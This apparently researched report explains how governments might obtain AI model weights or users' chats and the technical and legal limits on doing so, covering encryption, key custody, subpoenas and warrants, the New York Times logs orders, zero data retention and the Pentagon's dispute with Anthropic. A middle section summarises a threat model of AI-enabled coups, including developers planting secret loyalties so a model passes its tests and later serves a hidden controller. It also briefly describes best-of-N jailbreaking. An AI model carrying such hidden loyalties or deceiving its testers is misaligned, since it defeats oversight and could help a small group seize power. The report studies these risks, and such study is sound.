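# Technical limits on government access to AI model weights and user data

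## What might a government want from an AI company, and who can let it in?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and run them as chatbots for the public and as paid services for businesses and governments. They therefore hold both the models and a record of what people say to them, and a government may want either. Laws, courts and contracts put some limits on what it can take. Technical limits, such as encryption, secure hardware and the design of a company's systems, can leave the company unable to hand over what an official asks for, or able to do so only with other people's help. Engineers have built such limits into phones and messaging apps for years. AI services are harder to protect this way because the company's computers have to process a user's words to answer them.

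A foreign government's spies have to break in or recruit someone. The company's own government can do the same, but it can also send a court order, cancel a contract or arrest the chief executive, which makes it much harder to keep out.

### Weights, logs and live conversations

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, which engineers call inference, or retrain it. Training a model is expensive. The US policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a copy is cheap. RAND named only two things that a new holder would need. The first is computing power, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The second is the model's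 architecture, meaning its structure before training, which the holder might be able to work out from the weights.

A government that has a model's weights can run the model without the company seeing its questions, and for purposes the company would refuse. The refusals trained into the model are not much of an obstacle. Leicht points out in *Locked Down*, an essay on US control of AI, that anyone can train the guardrails out of a model whose weights are public, and a state with a private copy could do the same. Buying access gives a government less control, because the seller can still refuse. *I want the deal that the US government got* describes an arrangement between the two, quoting Anthropic on how its model Claude runs in classified cloud systems that defence contractors operate and Anthropic cannot access.

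User logs are stored records of prompts, answers and account details. They let a government see past activity, such as what someone asked eight months before anyone had a reason to watch them. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that people "pour their heart out" to ChatGPT about their medical problems.

Inference data means prompts and answers while the model is processing them, before the service stores anything. An agency with a tap at this point can read and copy a conversation as it happens, even if the service keeps nothing afterwards.

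### One message and its keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry paper, divides data into three states: in transit across a network, at rest in storage, and in use while a processor works on it. A message to a chatbot, such as a nurse's question about whether her hospital can sack her for joining a strike, passes through all three.

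The nurse's phone encrypts her message with a key it shares with the company's server. An agency tapping the cable sees scrambled bytes and learns only that she is using the service, but the server can decrypt the message. In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, the ends are the two friends talking, and the company carries text it cannot read. With a chatbot, as Axios noted, the company is one of the ends, so encryption in transit doesn't stop it from passing the nurse's question to the police.

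Once the model has replied, the company stores the exchange on disk in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises business customers AES-256, a cipher that nobody knows a practical way to break, so a thief who stole the disk could not read it. The company can still read the exchange, because its systems must decrypt it whenever the nurse scrolls back through her history. To move the key elsewhere, OpenAI lets business customers control their own encryption keys. It has also announced a long-term plan for client-side encryption, which encrypts messages on the user's own device and which, OpenAI wrote, would put them out of reach of "even OpenAI". This suggests that OpenAI can read messages that lack client-side encryption.

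After a question arrives and before it is stored, the model has to compute on it, and ordinary processors compute on unencrypted data. *Confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes the risk that unauthorised people may read or change data while a cloud service processes it in clear text. Customer-held keys help little here, since an ordinary server must decrypt the question before the model can answer.

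A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator. Outsiders should not be able to read or alter its data, or alter its code. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of outsiders includes system administrators, the service provider, the hardware's owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

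On a server without such protection, any of those outsiders could let a government in. Much the same people could access the model's weights. A company can encrypt the weights on disk, but the servers that answer users must hold them in usable form. An official who wants a copy will therefore go to whoever runs those servers, who may work for a cloud provider rather than the AI company.

Key custody means who holds the key that decrypts the data, and who can make them use it. In a Guam fraud case in early 2025, according to Brewster's *Microsoft gave FBI keys to unlock encrypted data, exposing major privacy flaw*, the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the recovery keys to three laptops. The laptops were encrypted with BitLocker, the disk encryption that comes with Windows. Microsoft had the keys in its cloud and handed them over. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys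 To The FBI, Report Claims* adds that the company gets about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help, because the user never backed up the key to Microsoft. In those cases the encryption is just as strong and the warrant just as valid, but Microsoft has no key to hand over.

### Four levels of pressure, three tests of durability

How far a limit holds depends on how hard the state pushes. Four levels cover the range.

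1. A routine legal demand is a warrant, subpoena or court order for particular records, which the company can read and contest. The Guam warrant was one.
2. A secret or bulk order either forbids the company to talk about it or covers many people at once. Under PRISM, the US National Security Agency collected user data from large internet companies, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked the documents in 2013.
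3. A compelled change or emergency order makes a company alter its system so that it gives access it did not give before, or uses exceptional powers to override its refusal. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a US law for directing private industry, to force the removal of safeguards from Claude.
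4. Seizure or intrusion outside the law means that agents take the servers or hack into them without authority. Sergey, in *Questioning Power*, a commentator's essay, imagines armed men arriving at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. A court might rule the raid illegal, but a company that had stood idle for three years would have dropped out of the race by then.

A technical limit can block access at one level but not at another. If a laptop owner keeps the recovery key only at home, Microsoft cannot hand it over in response to a warrant, but agents who search the house may find it.

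Pressure is the force a government applies today, while durability is how hard a limit is to undo. Durability depends on how many parties must agree to the change, how long it takes, and whether outsiders would notice. A clause in a company's contract that forbids some use of its model does badly on all three. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, observes that the company might quietly revise the wording if its chief executive or board changes. A statute does better, since repeal takes a majority in the legislature, some months and a public vote. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a trade-off in which laws are hard to establish and to remove, while company policies are easy to establish and to remove.

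The question about outsiders matters because a government can work around a law without repealing it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) lists cases from democracies. One is Quiet Skies, a secret scheme that scored US air travellers for risk. By the paper's account, legislators learned of it only after a leak.

### Why guard against one's own government?

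Most security work at AI companies aims to stop foreign thieves, and few people object to it. Guarding against the home government is more contentious. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak in his own name, ranks domestic surveillance by governments as a worse danger than privacy violations by foreign states or companies, because a government has unique power over its own residents. If the nurse's own government learned of her question, it could open a tax audit, whereas a foreign agency could do very little to her.

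One argument concerns mass surveillance. States already gather far more than they can read. New Savanna (2026) reproduces an interview in which the policy analyst Dean Ball recalled an intelligence agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to process a year's collection properly. Ball could not remember which agency, so the number deserves some caution. AI models can transcribe and sort the material at a scale that no workforce could match. Amodei adds that US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model can assemble these records, which reveal little individually, into a picture of anyone's whole life.

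The argument is stronger for conversations than for weights, because a government can find a substitute for one company's model but not for the nurse's chat history. Sorting and transcribing do not require the best model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can run models whose developers publish their weights.

The other argument is that a small group could use AI to seize power, and here the weights matter a great deal. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers to fire and civil servants to process paperwork. Their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been one of the main checks on rulers. Windows on Theory notes that East Germany needed one per cent of its population as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. Software doing the same work would not leak information,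 resign or refuse orders unless someone had built it to.

Forethought describes three ways this could end in a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Developers could plant secret loyalties, so that a system passes its tests and later acts for whoever secretly controls it. Or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. A private copy of a frontier model's weights, with the guardrails trained out and no company monitoring its use, would help with the first and third of these.

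Forethought said all this required AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, better than top human experts in the relevant fields. It said the loyalty scenarios also required armies and ministries to adopt that AI. Part of the capability requirement looks less remote now. In 2026, Leicht described Anthropic's best models as cyberweapons that could undermine critical infrastructure. Armies of obedient robots still seem more distant.

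The argument also applies to the companies. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects alongside heads of state as the most likely plotters, and thinks executives are best placed to plant secret loyalties. Its remedies include security against a company's own senior staff and more government oversight of AI projects. Technical limits that keep the government out but leave one chief executive in control of access would address only half of the worry.

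### The claim of an elected government

Many people think it is wrong for an AI company to keep the government out. Their argument grew sharper in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring Claude from mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2026) published the argument from precedent, that private firms supplied the US military with radar, jet engines and GPS without keeping a veto over how they were used. Supporters also argue that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters.

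Gantt makes the case more carefully, though he agrees with both of Anthropic's restrictions. He objects that company leaders set them on behalf of almost 350 million Americans who cannot vote those leaders out. He also thinks that private limits weaken the demand for public ones. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI. The public was angry, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. He suggests that nobody would have held a hearing if a contract clause had quietly prevented the abuse.

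The same conclusion has supporters well to the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Gruber (2026) quotes, argues more bluntly that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the country would have had every incentive to destroy that company. This is more a prediction than a justification, but anyone designing a technical limit has to take it into account.

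These arguments are strongest on weights and on what the armed forces may do with a model, and much weaker in the nurse's case. Winning an election has never entitled a government to read everyone's letters, which is why police need warrants. The claim also depends on voters being able to remove the people in charge, which they can no longer do in a seizure of power. Even without a seizure of power, "the elected government" may in practice mean a handful of officials. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the US executive's ability to impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute and without publishing its reasons.

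Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues against trusting either side and calls for new legal restrictions on military surveillance and autonomous weapons, along with stronger protections for companies that sell to the government. Gantt would agree with most of that, but the law in Gantt's own example came after the abuse. Leicht warns that when Congress acts late and in a rush, as with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it has often given the executive more power.

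## How do governments get users' chats, and can a company arrange to hold none?

The company can read the chats it stores, so a prosecutor who wants the nurse's chats can send it a demand. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written with e-mail in mind, governs most of these demands. The government must meet a stricter legal standard to get the contents of messages than to get information about an account.

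### Letters, subpoenas, orders and warrants

A preservation request is the weakest tool investigators have. They write to the company, without needing a judge, and ask it to save a copy of an account. OpenAI promises to keep the copy for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again (OpenAI, 2026). The company hands nothing over at this stage, but the copy remains available for a later warrant even if the user deletes her history after the request arrives.

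Government agencies can use a subpoena to get what companies call non-content data, such as a user's name, e-mail address and payment details. A grand jury can issue one without a finding that a crime probably took place, and some agencies can issue their own, called administrative subpoenas. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement sent Google an administrative subpoena about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a British PhD student at Cornell University. Trujillo (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accuses Google of breaking its promise to notify him. Notice matters because users cannot contest a subpoena they don't know about.

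With a court order, the government can get more detailed records of how somebody used an account, but still not what they wrote. A judge must first find specific facts suggesting that the records bear on a criminal investigation. This bar is low partly because of the third-party doctrine, under which Americans lose constitutional protection for much of the information they give a company.

OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent before it will hand over the content of chats, including prompts, answers and uploaded files. A judge signs a warrant only if there is probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime.

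OpenAI and Anthropic may both disclose data without legal process if they believe someone's life or safety is in immediate danger. The government can obtain the content of chats under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including section 702, which covers foreigners abroad. The FBI can also demand identity details in a National Security Letter without asking a judge. Both companies promise to tell users about a demand unless the law forbids it or an emergency makes telling them dangerous.

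### How often it happens

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts every six months.

| Company and period | Content requests | Answered with data | Accounts | Non-content requests | Answered with data | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 57 | 43 | 114 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 84 | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | not given | not given | 620 | not given | not given |
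| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 7 | 55 |

The newest OpenAI row comes from the company's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from its reports for the second half of 2025 and the second half of 2024. Requests of both kinds grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. In late 2025 OpenAI supplied data in five of every six content cases, but in one of the ten cases where police asserted an emergency.

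Anthropic also received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. Its previous report recorded none, and as of July 2026 Anthropic (2026) had published no report after the one for late 2025. Google's *Global requests for user information* doesn't list requests for Gemini chatbot data separately.

The law lets companies report national security demands only in wide ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249 requests, so the true number may be anywhere from zero to more than three times its count of content requests.

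These are small numbers for a service that hundreds of millions of people use every week. They also leave out chats that investigators find elsewhere, such as on a suspect's phone. Digital Trends reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. In one of them, a Missouri man suspected of damaging 17 cars let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible, and he pleaded guilty.

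### United States v. Heppner

The best-known case also began with a search of the user, not the company. In November 2025 FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and searched his home under a warrant. The papers and devices they took included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. He had written them to work out his defence after he knew he was a target, and later shared them with his lawyers, who claimed the documents were privileged.

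In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that attorney-client privilege covered his chats with Claude. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff found that the chats were not confidential because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts, could train on them and could disclose them to government authorities. He thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice, since Heppner said he meant to talk to counsel, but counsel had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own.

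The ruling's reasoning about confidentiality is its weakest part. Steptoe's *Public AI use not privileged*, a law firm's commentary, contrasts it with the common practice of allowing privilege over e-mail stored on a third party's servers, often under terms much like Claude's. A judge who followed that practice could still have ruled against Heppner on the other grounds. Prosecutors already had the documents, so the ruling did not give them any power to get chats from Anthropic.

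### The New York Times case, in two steps

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, and the court issued two separate orders about the logs.

The court first ordered OpenAI to keep data. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not committed to doing so. On May 13 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion. Days later she declined to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For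 Companies* (2025). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

Nobody outside OpenAI received a chat under this order. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with business customers using OpenAI's programming interface (the API). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, a setting under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers after it replies. OpenAI's duty under the order ended on September 26, 2025, but its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) told users that it was still holding a limited set of data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it.

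The second order required OpenAI to hand data over. The publishers asked for 120 million logs but accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused in November and ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her ruling on January 5, 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that unrelated chats counted as relevant because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, which a court can judge better from a broad range of answers. Stein relied on three protections for users: the smaller number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may see the logs.

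Press reports have often confused the two orders. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*, for instance, reports that a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to hand over 20 million deleted chats. The May order covered deleted chats but did not require OpenAI to hand any over. The order to produce chats came six months later.

For someone worried about the government, the preservation order matters more. A private plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit obtained an order that stopped scheduled deletion for most of OpenAI's users. While it was in force, the company held chats that people believed they had erased. OpenAI set those chats aside for use only in meeting legal obligations, which include criminal warrants.

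### Deleting sooner, or never storing

A company that deletes chats on a schedule limits how far back an investigator can look. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The same limit applies to Temporary Chat, which keeps conversations out of the user's history. By default, OpenAI also keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs it uses to look for abuse.

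A warrant served before the company erases a user's deleted chats still obtains them. It also obtains any chats the user never deleted, which for most people is probably the whole history. A preservation request pauses erasure for one account, and a judge can order the company to pause it for all users.

Under zero data retention, the company's servers hold a prompt only while the model processes it. Wang's order did not affect these customers because OpenAI had no stored copy to save. A warrant would still yield the customer's name, payment records and usage data. Agencies could also serve a warrant on the customer. If the nurse had typed her question into a hospital's own app, built on the API, the hospital might have kept the conversation even though OpenAI had not. Anthropic generally asks agencies that want a business customer's data to approach the customer first.

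The setting also has exceptions, which OpenAI sets out for developers:

- Some features, such as uploaded files and stored conversation threads, keep their data until the customer deletes it, even with zero data retention switched on.
- Background jobs write the answer to disk for about ten minutes.
- To save computing, the system may leave an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours.
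- OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for a person to review.
- OpenAI can withdraw the setting for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if it judges this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

None of these would give an investigator a long record of ordinary chats, but a customer offered "zero data retention" should still check which features it uses.

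Zero data retention is also a promise about how OpenAI configures its own servers. The company receives every prompt in readable form and chooses not to store it. A later section covers whether a government could order it to start logging.

### Keys that only the user has

People like to reread old conversations, which a service that stores nothing cannot offer. A company can instead store them in a form it cannot read. The nurse's phone generates a random key, encrypts the finished chat with it and uploads only the encrypted chat. To let her open her history on a second device, the phone computes a second key from her password, encrypts the first key with it and uploads the encrypted key. The company then has the encrypted chat and the encrypted key, but not her password.

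With a warrant, investigators can get both pieces and the account details. They can then try to guess the password on their own computers, which works if it is weak. They can also go to the nurse, but US courts disagree about whether the police may force a suspect to unlock her own data. If she forgets the password, she loses access to her history too.

Eamonn Maguire of Proton, which sells a privacy-focused AI assistant, told TechRadar that "you can't hand over what you can't read". This is true of stored chats, but a company could still copy each new prompt as it arrives, unless it uses something like confidential inference, which hides prompts from the operator while the model runs.

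Customer-managed keys in business products protect chats from a warrant less well than a key that never leaves the user's phone. They are stored in a cloud service, which decrypts the data whenever the AI company's software requests it. The customer can see a record of each use and can cut off access, but the government may still get readable chats if its warrant arrives first.

### Requests without a name

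A company could also store or process chats without knowing whose they are. Removing the name from an account is not enough, because the company can still connect the chats to a payment or a network address. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s, break the connection to the payment.

The company publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after division by N, gives the original number back. The nurse buys one question in four steps:

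1. Her phone picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends the company b = m·rᵉ mod N together with her payment.
2. The company signs b by computing bᵈ mod N. This equals mᵈ·r mod N, because the e and the d cancel out on r.
3. Her phone divides by r and is left with s = mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on m.
4. Later, with no account, the phone sends m, s and her question. The company checks that sᵉ mod N equals m and that nobody has spent m before.

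The company saw b when she paid and sees m when she asks. Since r was random, any b could have come from any m, so it cannot tell which of its customers is asking. (Real systems scramble m with a hash function first, to stop people forging tokens.)

Her network address would still identify her, so a second company has to relay the question. The relay company sees her address but only encrypted text, while the AI company sees the text but only the relay's address.

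A warrant to the AI company would then produce a list of people who bought tokens and a set of questions, but nothing linking the two. A second warrant to the relay might let investigators match buyers to questions by timing if both companies kept logs. People also identify themselves in what they write. A question that names the hospital, the ward and the date of a strike vote may point to one nurse. The 20 million logs in the Times case raise the same problem, since removing names and addresses does not remove every clue in the text.

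### Models on the user's own device

A model that runs on the nurse's own laptop sends nothing to anyone. With a warrant to the company that made it, the government could obtain at most a record that she had downloaded it. This is the strongest of these protections against a demand on the company, and it holds however hard the state presses, because the company has no part in the conversation.

Her laptop, though, may keep a full history, and the police can seize it with a warrant for her home. The FBI got Heppner's documents that way, and the phone in Missouri served the same purpose. Disk encryption helps only if the recovery key is not stored in someone else's cloud, as the Guam case showed. She would also give up some quality, because the largest models need far more memory than a laptop has.

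### Signal and Mullvad under a legal demand

No public case yet shows what happens when a court demands chats from an AI company that holds none, but two other services have faced equivalent demands.

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the maker of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, for names, addresses, payment details, network addresses and other information linked to two phone numbers. One number had no Signal account. For the other, Signal supplied the date and time the account was created and the date it last connected to the service. It had nothing else to give because it did not store message contents, contact lists or records of who talked to whom. A gag order at first barred Signal from mentioning the subpoena. After lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union objected, the government agreed to lift most of the order, and Signal published the subpoena and its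 reply.

Mullvad is a Swedish VPN, a service that hides customers' network addresses by passing their traffic through its own servers. Its accounts are random numbers with no name or email address attached. On April 18, 2023, at least six Swedish police officers came to its Gothenburg office with a warrant to search for and seize computers with customer data. Staff argued that no such data existed, so a seizure would be unlawful. The officers consulted the prosecutor and left without taking anything. This is Mullvad's own account, and the company had an interest in telling it, but it fits the way the service works.

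An AI company with zero data retention is closer to Mullvad than to Signal. Signal's servers never have the keys to messages, so even a dishonest administrator or a police officer with access to the servers could not read them. Mullvad's servers handle customers' traffic, and the protection comes from not keeping records of it. A chatbot's servers have more access than Mullvad's because they process the full text of every chat. The outcome of the Mullvad search also depended on the police accepting an argument about Swedish law. If they had ignored it, they could have taken the computers, though by the company's account they would have found no customer data on them.

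### What a company misses when it keeps nothing

AI companies check chats for misuse, and some misuse shows up only across many chats. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each version looks minor on its own. Aleah Houze, an OpenAI executive, described to reporters a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it.

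From June 2026, Anthropic therefore required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. By default no staff can read the data, but a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

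A company's human reviewers can report a chat to the police without any government request. In September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, who described her Claude conversation as a diary, wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day, according to the arrest report, she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the chat, and a reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it. Officers arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, published in October, counts it as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that another person may view, so the charge may depend on Anthropic's staff being able to read what she wrote.

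If Anthropic had stored nothing, its software could still have refused to answer her, but no reviewer could have gone back to read the two messages together. Nobody can say whether she meant it. OpenAI made the opposite mistake with the Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada. Its safety team had flagged the shooter's account over conversations about gun violence, but the company decided that they did not meet its threshold for telling the police. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the lawsuit, the account was flagged eight months before the attack.

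Companies initiate far more disclosures than governments demand. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, while governments made 794 requests of all kinds to OpenAI. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, but most other referrals are up to them. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that since July 2026 Anthropic has allowed itself to share personal data with the authorities whenever it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to deal with illegal activity. That is broader than the danger of death or serious injury that both companies require before they answer an emergency request. A government that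 wanted more chats without warrants could press Anthropic to interpret "illegal activity" broadly.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to detect patterns across chats without holding them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its logs on its own infrastructure, automated software checks related conversations together, and OpenAI learns only the type of problem and how severe it is. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a similar design, with logs in the customer's own cloud account and flags that go to the customer's staff. Until Anthropic's system is ready, some customers may use its newest models with zero retention. Under either design, an investigator with a warrant to the company would get alerts and account data, and would have to ask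 the customer, such as a bank or hospital, for the conversations.

The checking software is the weak point because it has to read the logs, and whoever controls it decides what it looks for and how much it reports. Neither system covers personal accounts. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic already keeps the chats of its individual subscribers. If the nurse asked about the strike from her own account, the company has a record of her question.

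## What powers can a government use to obtain or control a frontier model?

A warrant for a user's chats names one account and covers records that already exist, but there is no equally settled procedure for obtaining or controlling the model itself. When the US government has wanted something from developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models), it has used laws about wartime factories, sabotaged equipment and sensitive exports. This section covers American cases because most leading developers are American.

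A government may want four things from such a company, and getting one does not automatically bring the others.

| What the government wants | Legal instrument | Has it used this on an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| To use the model on its own terms | Contract; Title I of the Defense Production Act; exclusion as a "supply chain risk" | Contract and exclusion, yes. It has only threatened to use the Act. |
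| To test the model before release | Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary | Yes, in 2026 |
| A copy of the weights | No law written for the purpose | No forced transfer is publicly known |
| To decide who else may use the model | Export controls; informal pressure | Yes, in June 2026 |

### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make a company accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Title VII lets the government demand information from companies.

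President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs, the results of red-team tests (in which people try to make a model misbehave), and who held their model weights and how they protected them. It did not require developers to hand over the weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Title I of the Defense Production Act is a much harsher tool. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who distinguishes two orders the Pentagon might give Anthropic. One would demand Claude as it is, without the contract terms that forbid some uses, and the other would require Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself stops refusing. Rozenshtein thought the first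 order was more likely and that the law on it was unsettled.

Whether Anthropic could refuse a priority order for Claude without usage terms depends largely on whether that counts as the same product it already supplies. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could reply that it already has Claude and only wants to keep using it. Anthropic would have a stronger case against an order to retrain Claude, because the model the Pentagon wanted would not exist yet.

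Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived them that November and then extended them twice more. The latest extension, which moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, is one sentence in a stopgap spending law of September 2026, so nobody had to vote on whether the Act should reach AI models. As of December 5 there was no sign of a further extension, though a House committee had approved a longer renewal in April. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, which do not include the priority power or the information power.

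### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon did not initially object to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, with both bans in place.

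In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary), ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. Amodei exchanged drafts by e-mail with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

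On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the second treated it as essential.

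Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day. Hegseth had chosen to exclude the company rather than carry out the threat to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Even so, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an e-mail to Amodei about the latest contract draft on the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice.

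### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes with similar wording. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from a 2018 procurement law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

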